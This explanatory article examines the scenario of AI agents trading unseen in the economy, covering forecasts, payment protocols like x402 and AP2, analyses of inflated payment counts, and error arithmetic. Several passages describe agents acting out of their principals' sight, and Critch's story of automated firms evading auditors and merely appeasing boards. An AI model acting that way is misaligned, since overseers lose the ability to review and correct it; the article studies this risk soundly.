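# Societies of AI agents interacting unseen in the economy: the scenario, its assumptions and the objections to it

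## What does the scenario say, and what does it assume?

An agent economy is the set of markets and exchanges in which AI agents deal with one another. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, accounts or payments. It can book a flight, for example, rather than just recommend one as a chatbot would. Since about 2025, some writers, several of them at AI companies, have described a near future in which very large numbers of agents buy, sell, negotiate and coordinate across the economy, faster than people can follow and mostly out of their sight. These writers disagree about what would happen to human work in such an economy, and seldom explain what would have to be true for it to come about.

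The best-known version is a short personal account by Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, in *Import AI 438* (2025), an issue of his newsletter. On a walk around his town, Clark saw no drones or delivery robots, and his social media feeds looked much as they always had. Yet a coding agent had built him a predator-prey simulation in about five minutes, and that kind of program had once taken him several weeks. He concluded that most AI progress stays hidden from anyone without the time, curiosity and access to look for it. He predicted that by the summer of 2026, many people who work with the most capable AI systems would feel that they lived in a parallel world to everyone else.

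Clark expected the "AI economy" to move very fast compared with the rest of the economy, as the cryptocurrency economy had, though the AI economy already touches far more of ordinary economic life. It would leave physical traces, such as data centres, shortages of computing power and strange billboards in San Francisco. But most of its activity would take place on websites that only AI systems read, in spaces that AI systems build "for trading with one another", and in "great and mostly invisible seas of tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

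The scenario is a forecast by Clark, an executive whose company sells such agents, and it starts from an evening or so he spent with one. He gives no figure for how much agents trade, and he does not say that human labour will stop mattering, although readers sometimes take the essay that way. Part of the prediction is about how people would feel, and that part could come true even if no agent ever paid another.

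In *Import AI 441*, Clark describes how, in January 2026, he set several research agents to work from a coffee shop and went for a hike while they read thousands of papers, cross-checked the data and wrote reports. Clark was the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Setting the agents to work was delegation, a principal's transfer of a task to an agent with the authority and budget to carry it out. Clark gave the agents little authority, since they only read and wrote. *Agentic markets*, a 2026 article, describes commercial cases in which agents have more. A shopper states a loose aim in ordinary language, and the agent works out what the shopper probably wants, sifts the alternatives and completes the purchase.

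### Virtual agent economies

Three months before Clark's essay, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, had given the idea an academic form in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. In computing, a sandbox is a closed-off space where a program can run without damaging anything outside. The word describes what the researchers would like to see more than what they expect.

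Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, and emergent if it arises as a side effect of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. A closed test market that a regulator sets up for trading agents would be intentional and nearly impermeable. Assistants that shop on the open web with their owners' bank cards would be emergent and highly permeable. The researchers concede that a fully permeable agent economy is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy and is no longer a sandbox.

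Permeability comes in degrees, but reducing it to zero would not be useful, because agents that could never deliver anything to people would be pointless. One way to lower it is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, so that a collapse of prices among agents would not immediately reach people's savings. The main reason to lower permeability is to limit contagion. The worry is something like the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading set off a sudden fall in share prices, but in a market with more connections to everything else.

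They claim that a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident unless somebody changes course. They give two reasons. The first is that agents are multiplying and now have common technical standards for communicating with each other and with outside software. The second is that permeability is a collective outcome that no single actor controls, presumably because any one firm gains by connecting its agents to real customers and real money, whatever the others do. Restraint would therefore require coordination, which is hard to arrange. This second reason explains why an open agent economy would be difficult to close once it existed, but it doesn't establish that one is forming or how big it will be. The authors themselves introduce this default path as an assumption from which the paper proceeds.

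Their holiday example illustrates what agents would do in such a market. Two people want to go away on the same dates, and their assistants, A and B, both try to book the same accommodation through a third agent, C. Each assistant also knows what its user cares about, such as the beach or public transport, and which other errands are waiting. The assistants can bid against each other, or one can give way in return for compensation in the agents' currency.

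The paper gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how this works. Suppose A's principal values the flat at 60 units more than the next best place, and B's principal values it at 100 units more. If B pays A 80 units to withdraw, B's principal gets something worth 100 for 80, and A's principal gets 80 for giving up something worth 60. Both are 20 units better off, the flat goes to the person who values it more, and A has 80 units to spend on another errand that matters more to its principal.

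Any payment between 60 and 100 would have been acceptable to both sides. But the bargain depends on those two figures, which the assistants inferred from what they knew of the holidaymakers, neither of whom had stated a figure. If A's estimate was too low, A has sold a holiday that its holidaymaker wanted to keep, at a price that person never saw, and they may not find out about the sale.

### Forerunners

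The idea is older than today's language models. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. If every company does the same, algorithm-run banks end up lending to algorithm-run firms that make goods for other algorithm-run firms, and the economy grows without serving anyone.

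Alexander then raised the obvious objection himself, that every firm depends on human demand, directly or indirectly. The first companies must sell to people, the next ones can sell to companies that sell to people, and so on. Similar reasoning puts human shareholders at the bottom of every chain of ownership. He could see only accidental ways out of this. A steel firm that accepts mining robots as payment and a robot firm that accepts steel could, in principle, trade with each other for ever without any human customer. Or a hundred layers of firms might each serve the layer below slightly wrongly, and the errors might add up until the top layer did nothing that any person wanted. His one real example of algorithms getting stuck in a loop with each other was a small one, in which two of them bid the price of a book on fly genetics up to more than $20 million. He also said he did not expect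 the future to look like this.

Unlike Alexander, who relied on accident, the AI researcher Andrew Critch relied on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of firms in materials, construction, property and utilities. Firms that hand management to software close deals faster, and the rest fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards of directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to live.

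Critch tells the story in three versions. Managers are automated first in one and engineers in another, while in the third, banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because, in his view, the pressure to produce does not depend on who takes which step. But they all assume, without a separate argument, that competition keeps rewarding more automation at every stage.

In February 2026, the analysis firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published a version of the scenario that moved share prices. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is written as a memo from June 2028. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, mass displacement of white-collar workers has pushed US unemployment to 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%, and the economy is in a deflationary spiral. In the memo, AI agents also route payments around card fees. According to Bloomberg's *AI’s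 Money Bots Are Here and Everyone Wants to Handle Their Cash* (2026), that idea wiped billions of dollars off the value of Visa, Mastercard and American Express in one day. The share price movements are evidence of investors' mood at the time, and of little else. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded with a rebuttal that drew on current economic data.

The memo and Alexander's essay contradict each other on demand, though their scenarios look alike. Brady (2026), in Fortune's newsletter for chief executives, described the memo's premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Demand can collapse this way only if people are still the customers, so that lost wages mean lost sales. In Alexander's economy the customers are machines, so sales continue even when people lose their wages.

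### The premises

Without their plots, these accounts come down to some or all of five premises:

1. Agents work reliably over long chains of steps.
2. Principals delegate to them widely, and let them spend money.
3. Agents deal directly with other agents.
4. People do not see what the agents do.
5. The value that agents produce does not depend on human labour.

The weak version of the scenario depends on only the first four assumptions, while the strong version also depends on the fifth. Clark's essay describes the weak version, and Alexander and Critch describe the strong one. Citrini's memo falls somewhere between, since the workers displaced in it are white-collar and much human labour is not. Tomašev and colleagues open with the strong version, an economy in which agents generate value "independently of human labor", but nearly everything they say later about permeability and contagion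 would also hold in the weak one.

AI agents' reliability and people's willingness to delegate to them can each increase without the other. AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, links the two in a footnote, where most people are at first reluctant to allow purchases without oversight, and small automatic purchases become normal over a few years as the systems grow more reliable and earn trust. That sequence is plausible, but a firm may refuse to let an excellent agent sign contracts because the law is unclear about who would be liable, and a careless user may give a credit card to a bad agent.

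*The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful decision to them. The paper says a proper causal test would need comparable data on delegated tasks, automated settlement (the completed transfer of money for a transaction), the completeness of audit logs and how often people override the system. It instead uses figures for AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and projections for the labour market. All of these could rise steeply even if employees only consulted AI and still made every purchase themselves.

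The scenario also assumes that agents deal directly with one another. Ten million assistants ordering shoes from shops' ordinary web pages would not form an agent economy in the sense that Clark or Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, because each would be dealing with a shop rather than bargaining with another agent.

Some writers would remove the principal altogether. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes, rather than predicts, agents that hold their own cryptographic wallets, own assets and carry identities "independent of any human operator". The delegation premise would then no longer apply, because nobody would be delegating. But Alexander's question about ownership would come up again, since somebody has to put the first money into the wallet and will probably want something in return.

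The labour premise matters most to people who work for a living, and the other four premises do not imply it. Economists distinguish augmentation, in which AI raises the value or amount of human work, from substitution, in which AI does work that people would otherwise have been paid to do. In the holiday flat example, assistant A is a substitute for a travel agent if it does what the travel agent used to do for a fee. If agent C lets one letting manager look after three times as many flats, and she hires more cleaners, their extra work is augmentation. In both cases people still build the flat and change the sheets, so the four premises of the weak version can all be true of this market while human labour supplies most of what the holidaymaker pays for.

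The strong version therefore requires machines that do the physical work as well as software that bargains, which is why robots appear early in both Alexander's story and Critch's. It also has to exclude an intermediate case that Clark discusses in *Import AI 447* (2026), where he reviews a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* supposes that machines can do the vast majority of tasks. People then move into monitoring and verifying the machines' work, and how well they do that determines how much they control the economy and benefit from it. Human work might take up few hours in such an economy and still be indispensable.

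Clark himself has not settled on either side. In a speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, which he printed in *Import AI 477*, he said that AI systems can now "augment, extend, and automate aspects of human labor". That sentence covers both augmentation and substitution, but not their proportions.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

The scenario assumes that people do not see what agents do, but "unseen" can mean that the public does not notice, that the people or organizations the agents act for do not review their actions, or that nobody could reconstruct what happened. Writers switch freely between these meanings, though evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

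Clark's walk around his town concerns what the public notices. If "unseen" means only that the public doesn't notice, the premise assumes very little. Hardly anyone notices how banks clear payments between themselves or how a port schedules its containers, yet specialists watch both closely. An agent economy could also be well supervised without the public noticing it.

Review by the principal is more demanding. Clark did not know what his agents were reading while he hiked. He could read their reports when he got back, but he was unlikely to check them against thousands of papers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them as they act, and the limits have to be set beforehand. Review is also harder when agents call on other agents. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent calls on a second,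 which calls on a third, which calls on a fourth, and the user sees only the first one's answer. Oversight means that people can learn what agents are doing in time, understand it and stop or correct it, so a full report is not enough if it arrives after the money has gone.

The last meaning is the most serious. In Critch's production web, auditors with full legal powers still learn very little because the records they need do not exist. Tomašev and colleagues make the milder claim that there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system, because the agents belong to many different people and organisations. In that case, an investigator with a court order can still collect the scattered records and put them together.

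Critch's mechanism also looks doubtful now. He supposed that a move to digital currencies would eliminate the paper trail, but *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents trade on blockchains, which are shared ledgers, partly so that they can prove their past performance to strangers. The proposal doesn't show that agents actually pay each other that way. Even a complete ledger would show only who paid whom and how much. It would record that B paid A 80 units over a holiday flat, but not how A arrived at 60.

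The reasons would be in the messages between the agents, but people could find them only if someone had stored the messages and could read them. In *Import AI 443*, written in February 2026 after a first look at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Clark doubted that people could read such messages without help. He pictured people entering online spaces full of agents that talk in unfamiliar languages and trade in currencies designed for agents. To follow any of it, people would have to send in "translation agents" of their own, and would need a way to ensure that those agents kept working for them.

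## How do agents pay one another today, and how much do they trade?

Agents can already pay for things without a person taking part in the transaction. The most widely used method is x402, a protocol (a set of rules for how programs interact) that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its payments normally settle on blockchains, where anyone can look them up, so outsiders can count them almost one by one. Several groups have done so and broadly agree that little money has moved through x402, but they have much more trouble determining how much of it agents spent.

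### A two-cent purchase

Suppose an agent preparing a market report needs a company's record from a data service that charges two cents for it. In the process described in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the agent first requests the record from the service's server, much as a browser requests a web page. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a status code that, according to Visa, the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a time when paying for content online would be routine. The reply also includes the price, the address to pay and the accepted kinds of payment.

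The agent chooses one of these and signs an authorisation to move two cents from its wallet, an account on a blockchain, to the service's wallet. Signing requires the wallet's secret key. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token) whose issuer keeps it worth one dollar. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.

The server now contacts a facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers. Once the facilitator confirms that the authorisation is valid, the server looks up the record. The facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the small network fee ("gas") itself, and reports back when the payment has settled. The server sends the record only after that.

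A person is involved only before the payments start. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, compares the arrangement to an allowance: a developer puts stablecoins into the agent's wallet, and the agent spends them as it works, without asking anyone to approve each purchase. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, points out that this sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes other wallets in which an agent can only propose a payment for a person to approve, although approving a two-cent payment can easily cost more than the payment itself.

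Afterwards the blockchain holds the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. It does not show what the agent bought or whether the data arrived, because the request and the reply travelled over the ordinary web, and only the two parties could have kept copies. It also does not show who controls either address. The two-cent payment itself may not appear, because Circle, the company behind USDC, offers a version of x402 that collects many signed authorisations and settles only the net balances on the blockchain.

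### Buying with a mandate

Visa separates small payments between programs, which it calls micro commerce, from "macro commerce", in which an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person. A fixed card fee would be far more than the price of a two-cent sale but is small relative to the price of a flight, and macro purchases mostly stay on the card networks. The difficulty with these purchases is permission, because card payments rely on the assumption that a person clicked "buy", and a shop that receives an order from an agent cannot tell whether anyone wanted it.

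The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or do and up to what limit. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a consumer who wants a particular pair of trainers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, as long as they cost less than €250.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent first drafts those limits. The consumer then reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on fixed code rather than a language model. The specification calls the signed limits an open mandate, since no particular purchase exists yet. An open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other program can use it, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.

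On Tuesday the shop sends the agent a signed statement of the basket and the price. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. The shop checks the basket against the consumer's limits. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the budget, and only then releases a credential that the shop can charge. At €260 the purchase would fail these checks, and the agent would get an error. The agent may not use the same open mandate for another basket until it has received such a rejection, which stops it from buying the trainers twice.

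So the consumer signs once, in advance, and need never see the final basket. AP2 also has a mode in which the consumer sees and signs the final basket, but according to the specification an ordinary online checkout would often do as well. The record is far better than x402's. It contains what the consumer allowed, what the shop offered and what the agent paid, with cryptographic links that would expose any later change. But it is private and split among the agent, the shop, the card provider and the payment processor. Someone who had the whole record could prove that an agent had overspent, but not that it had chosen badly within its limits.

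The AP2 specification does not yet define how long anyone must keep these records or exactly how they would be used to settle a dispute. Passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is also outside its current scope, so AP2 has no standard mandate for the chain of agents in Tomašev and colleagues' illustration.

AP2 and x402 can work together, and AP2's published sample code includes an x402 purchase with no person present. Two other protocols handle the communication around a purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, gives an agent a standard way to use outside tools, such as a database. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another, exchange messages and keep track of a shared task. Neither helps an agent decide whether a stranger is honest. ERC-8004, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is meant to help with this through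 public registries of agents' identities, customers' ratings and independent checks on agents' work. In the two-cent example, the agent could find the data service through A2A, look up its ratings under ERC-8004 and pay it through x402, while an AP2 mandate would prove that the agent had permission to spend the money.

### Who is paying whom?

The blockchain-analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Hodge, who also includes the Solana and Polygon blockchains, counts 198.9 million settlements since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total. The mean is about 26 cents, raised by a small number of much larger transfers.

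People usually cite these totals as evidence that agents have begun to trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them by examining individual payments on Base.

Blockchain transactions are not labelled as x402 payments. They show only that USDC moved under a signed authorisation, which other software also uses. The researchers therefore counted a transfer only if it had the authorisation marker and one of 30 known facilitators, drawn from two independent directories, had submitted it. This rule identified 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Counting every transfer with the marker would have raised the total to $772 million, and counting all the USDC that the relaying addresses ever sent would have raised it to $42.3 billion.

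It was harder to tell real customers from operators who were paying themselves. Investigators of fake trading usually look for accounts that are active around the clock, sums that repeat exactly, and many wallets with one funder. These signs work poorly here because an honest agent also runs day and night, pays the same fixed price for each request, and often draws its money from a company treasury. Ling and colleagues instead asked only whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced where the paying wallets got their funds and where the receiving wallets sent theirs, grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, and sorted every payment by what they could prove from the trace.

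| Type of payment | What the trace proves | Share of payments | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one linked group, though some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

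Nearly all the self-payment came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other on the 28th. The largest internal group belongs to an operator that advertises as lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments into one hub. The hub took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent. They allow that a company could be doing its internal bookkeeping this way on behalf of real customers, though the payments would then be bookkeeping entries rather than 31.6 million sales.

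At most $20.3 million, or 46% of the value, could be genuine, including all the internal payments. Counting only money that reached an outsider lowers the maximum to $12.8 million. The minimum is $187,861, the amount that services advertised in Coinbase's public catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them. The true figure could be anywhere in between, because a private service that never advertises would look the same on the blockchain as an operator's spare wallet. The researchers also trained models to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour, and the models flagged 88% of them as resembling the manufactured kind. The researchers concede that the models may have learned a stereotype, because real agents behave in much the same way.

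Operators have an incentive to pad the count because public indexes rank services by the number of completed payments, and the prices of some crypto tokens rest on claims about throughput. An operator that pays itself gets its money back, and the facilitator covers the gas. Ling and colleagues put the gas for the entire count at about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent per payment. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was less than half of that.

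Agents also had little to buy. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 resources for sale on Base in June 2026, but the listings named only 811 distinct payment recipients, and two mass-produced sets made up 77% of the listings. Of those recipients, 624 had received at least one payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 replied with a working demand for payment.

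Even real buyers may not be agents, since anyone can write a script that pays through x402 on a timer, and its payments look exactly like an agent's. Hodge tried to set upper and lower bounds on the agents' share. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. His looser test then counted as an agent any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have bought from more than one seller. About 7.5% of the remaining money passed the looser test and 0.6% passed the stricter one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 over some sixteen months.

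Hodge assumes that an agent shops around, and he admits that an agent with one job, which pays one service the same price all day, would fail his tests, so his range may well be too low. Its bottom end happens to be close to Ling and colleagues' minimum of $187,861, but he looked at how the payers behaved, while they looked at where the money went.

Other estimates of the real trade are of the same order of magnitude. Copper's *Opening bell*, a newsletter from a digital-asset firm, puts genuine settlement on Base at about $29 million after excluding the self-paying wallets of November 2025 and one dominant Solana wallet. Visa and the data firm Artemis reported $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, after excluding the fake and test payments they could identify. Visa's article says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents. The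 109.6 million transactions probably still include many fictitious or internal payments, since Ling and colleagues found that 85% of the payments on Base alone were of these kinds.

Trackers' estimates of agent spending can differ widely even over a single month. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* reports that Noah Levine, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, checked a claim that agents had spent $24 million in 30 days. The raw data he used showed about $3 million, or $1.6 million after he removed wash trades, in which the same party is both buyer and seller.

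The scenario needs agents to trade with one another, and the payment map shows little sign that they do. If agents hired one another, an agent that sold a service would often spend some of its income on services from others, and money would move along chains. Ling and colleagues found almost no such chains. The map looks like a set of separate stars, each with many wallets paying into one hub. They point out that an honest metered service would produce the same shape, so the stars don't prove that anything is fake, but they don't look much like agents trading among themselves either. A more direct figure comes from ASPERN's public tracker, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, which in autumn 2026 put the total settled between agents at $1.0 million.

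The timing of payments also suggests human involvement. Wallets that pay the advertised services are active for only part of the day, while the large operators' fleets run at an almost constant rate around the clock. If agents are buying from those services, people seem to be setting their tasks during working hours.

### Why the total rises while trade falls

*Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026), published in the trade newspaper American Banker in September, reported that volume on x402 had fallen 93% during the year. A month later, the Chainalysis report gave a cumulative total of 138 million payments. Both can be right, because a cumulative total keeps rising when volume falls, only more slowly.

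About 111 million of the 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues counted took place in 2025. From January to June 2026 the rate was around 145,500 a day, roughly a tenth of what it had been in the peak months, though this still added about a million payments a week to the total. Hoang (2026) had already reported in February, using Artemis data, that transactions had dropped by more than 92%. A copy of the story on the exchange MEXC gives daily averages of 731,000 in December and 57,000 in February.

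The boom never involved many customers. It took off in October 2025 with PING, a crypto token that people could create by making x402 payments. The number of payments then rose sharply, while the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December and 14,581 in January. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each settlement, and the longest decline in the series started that day. Some of the big fleets were closing down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes. Still, a small fee is far more likely to drive away traffic that exists because settlement is free than to drive away paying customers.

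"Volume" can mean the number of payments or the money in them, and in 2026 the two diverged. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) counted 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, the most in any week of the year so far, but they totaled only $367,950, or about four cents each. The record week, in November 2025, had 20.1 million transfers totaling just over $10 million. Between those two weeks, the number of transfers fell by 57% and the money by 96%, so a 93% fall in volume is more consistent with the drop in money than with the drop in transfers.

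x402 is meant for small payments, so a rising number of smaller payments may simply mean that agents are making more requests to cheap services. Chainalysis found some signs of this. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap was 18 minutes. Around 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. The firm's head of research, Eric Jardine, expects exponential growth.

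Those figures carry less weight because fleets that operators run to inflate the count also spend money as soon as they have it, and their owners also top them up. Ling and colleagues found that operators' wallets were the most persistent in their data. The fictitious payers were active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for wallets that bought from advertised services. Hodge tried to filter out these fleets and estimates that the remaining agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

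### Agents on the register

ERC-8004, a public register of agents, ought to make it possible to check who is paying. It drew more than 170,000 registrations in its first few months. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that most were placeholders. A usable entry links to a file that describes the agent and gives at least one address where it answers. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base were usable, or about 12,000 agents altogether.

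The ratings were worse, and an agent that consulted them before paying a stranger would have learned very little. Reviewers used scales that nobody could compare, and they seldom attached proof that they had hired the agent. A false review cost around five cents on Ethereum and well under one cent on the other two blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, the researchers classed between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybils, which are multiple identities that one party controls or coordinates. Without the Sybils' reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base and 16% of those on Ethereum would have no valid rating left.

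The register is much larger now, but ASPERN's figures for the autumn suggest that its quality has not changed much. Of the 1.68 million registrations the tracker had read, 12% had a readable description. Ten addresses had written 38% of the ratings. 446 addresses made 87% of the agent payments that ASPERN could read. Of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, it could match 584 to a named agent.

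### Shopping for people

Public ledgers contain little information about the agents that most people are likely to meet, which help them buy shoes and flights. The buyers on x402 are mostly developers' programs paying for data and computing power, and a purchase that a shopper's assistant makes with a bank card isn't recorded there. PaymentsJournal took a month in which x402 averaged 131,000 payments and $28,000 a day as a sign that consumers "may not be on board with agentic commerce yet", but those figures don't support that conclusion.

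Retailers and technology companies have prepared for AI shoppers. Forrester, a research firm, reviewed the main events from mid-November 2025 to March 2026 and found many announcements, including a partnership between the clothing chain Gap and Google to support shopping inside the Gemini app. Much of this does not yet amount to delegating purchases to an agent. For example, the checkout protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, as Hodge describes it, lets a user complete a purchase during a conversation with an assistant, so the user is still present at the time of payment.

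The software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced about a fifth of online sales worldwide, or $262 billion, in the 2025 holiday season, the most recent to have finished. Salesforce sells agents to retailers, and it counts a sale as "influenced" even if a person only looked at a product recommendation and then bought in the usual way. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people have let an agent spend their money, and it may mostly reflect recommendation software that shops have used for years.

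### Moltbook

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could watch. It raised the question of who is really acting in a new form. Within days its claimed membership passed a million agents. Posts in which agents founded a religion or complained about their owners spread around the world, and the site prompted Clark's remarks about translation agents.

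People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone in early February, reported that the 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 owners and that the site could not check whether a poster was an AI system. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used posting times to look for signs of human intervention. The software that most of the agents ran on wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts on a regular schedule, and instructions from its owner disrupt that pattern. Li examined six of the viral episodes and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written about a third of all the comments.

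Regular timing was evidence for autonomy on Moltbook, but in the x402 data it raised the suspicion that an operator was inflating the number of payments. Both patterns are what a program on a timer would produce. Timing can therefore show whether a person was at the keyboard, but not whether the program was doing anything that somebody wanted. Ling and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, noting that an honest agent on a schedule would also pay at exact intervals.

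The excitement about Moltbook did not lead to much trade. In February 2026, when Moltbook was widely covered in the news, Artemis counted only 57,000 x402 payments a day.

### Agents inside firms

Some of the largest groups of agents do not trade in public. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after working on it for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century of running nonstop. By comparison, 14,581 wallets made an x402 payment on Base in January 2026, and many of those wallets belonged to a few operators.

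Agents that work for one company don't need to pay one another. OpenAI was the only principal of the 10,000 agents that settled one of the best-known problems in mathematics, so it could assign tasks and computing power itself, as a firm does with its employees. Agents in such a team don't need stablecoins, mandates or ratings from strangers. The team barely belongs to an agent economy, though its members may depend on each other's work far more closely than any two agents with wallets on Base. Payment data can therefore badly overstate or understate how much agents interact, because they include millions of transfers in which nobody bought anything and leave out teams like this one.

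## Can agents work through long chains of tasks without being checked?

One objection to the scenario's premise that agents work reliably over long chains of steps is that small error rates compound. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one error ruins the job. The probability of finishing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time, and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of its 100-step jobs. To finish 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.95% of its steps right, which is about one error in 2,000 steps.

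The same argument would imply that most human organisations could not function. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, mentions research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks at between one in 200 and one in 100. At those rates, a person working alone would complete a 100-step job between 37% and 61% of the time. Firms still pay wages and ship goods because people notice many of their own mistakes and colleagues catch others. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out this checking.

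The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, and agents can be more or less reliable without it. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in one job out of every hundred, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no other errors. It still gets 99% of its steps right, but it now finishes 99% of its jobs. Shared errors do harm when agents are supposed to correct one another. If three agents are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time, the same as a single agent, when they all make the same mistakes.

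Real models fall in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one of their datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In an economy where agents run on a handful of models, they would therefore catch fewer of each other's errors than the same number of agents whose errors were independent.

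### Checking and retrying

A checker changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose that an agent gets a task right with probability p, and that a checker catches a fraction c of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one. The agent tries again whenever the checker rejects its work. On each attempt there are two ways to finish: a right answer, with probability p, or a wrong answer that the checker misses, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The probability that the answer finally accepted is right is therefore

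p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this comes to 91%, after an average of fewer than two attempts. The effect on a chain is larger. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the same checker inspects every step, each accepted step is right about 99.9% of the time, and the agent's success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50%, but retrying is useless on a task that an agent always fails. An agent that keeps retrying such a task will also eventually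 produce a wrong answer that the checker misses.

If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, unlimited retries with a 90% checker would give a right answer on about 64% of all the tasks, rather than the 91% the formula gives for an agent with an even chance on every task. A principal would do better to stop the agent after three rejections and take the task back. On the hopeless third, the checker would then accept a wrong answer 27% of the time, and the agent would return the task unfinished the other 73%.

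Retrying also works only if the mistake can be undone. A program that fails its tests wastes some computing time, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover. A checker may be very good at catching one kind of error and miss another. AP2's spending checks, for example, don't catch a foolish purchase within the consumer's limit.

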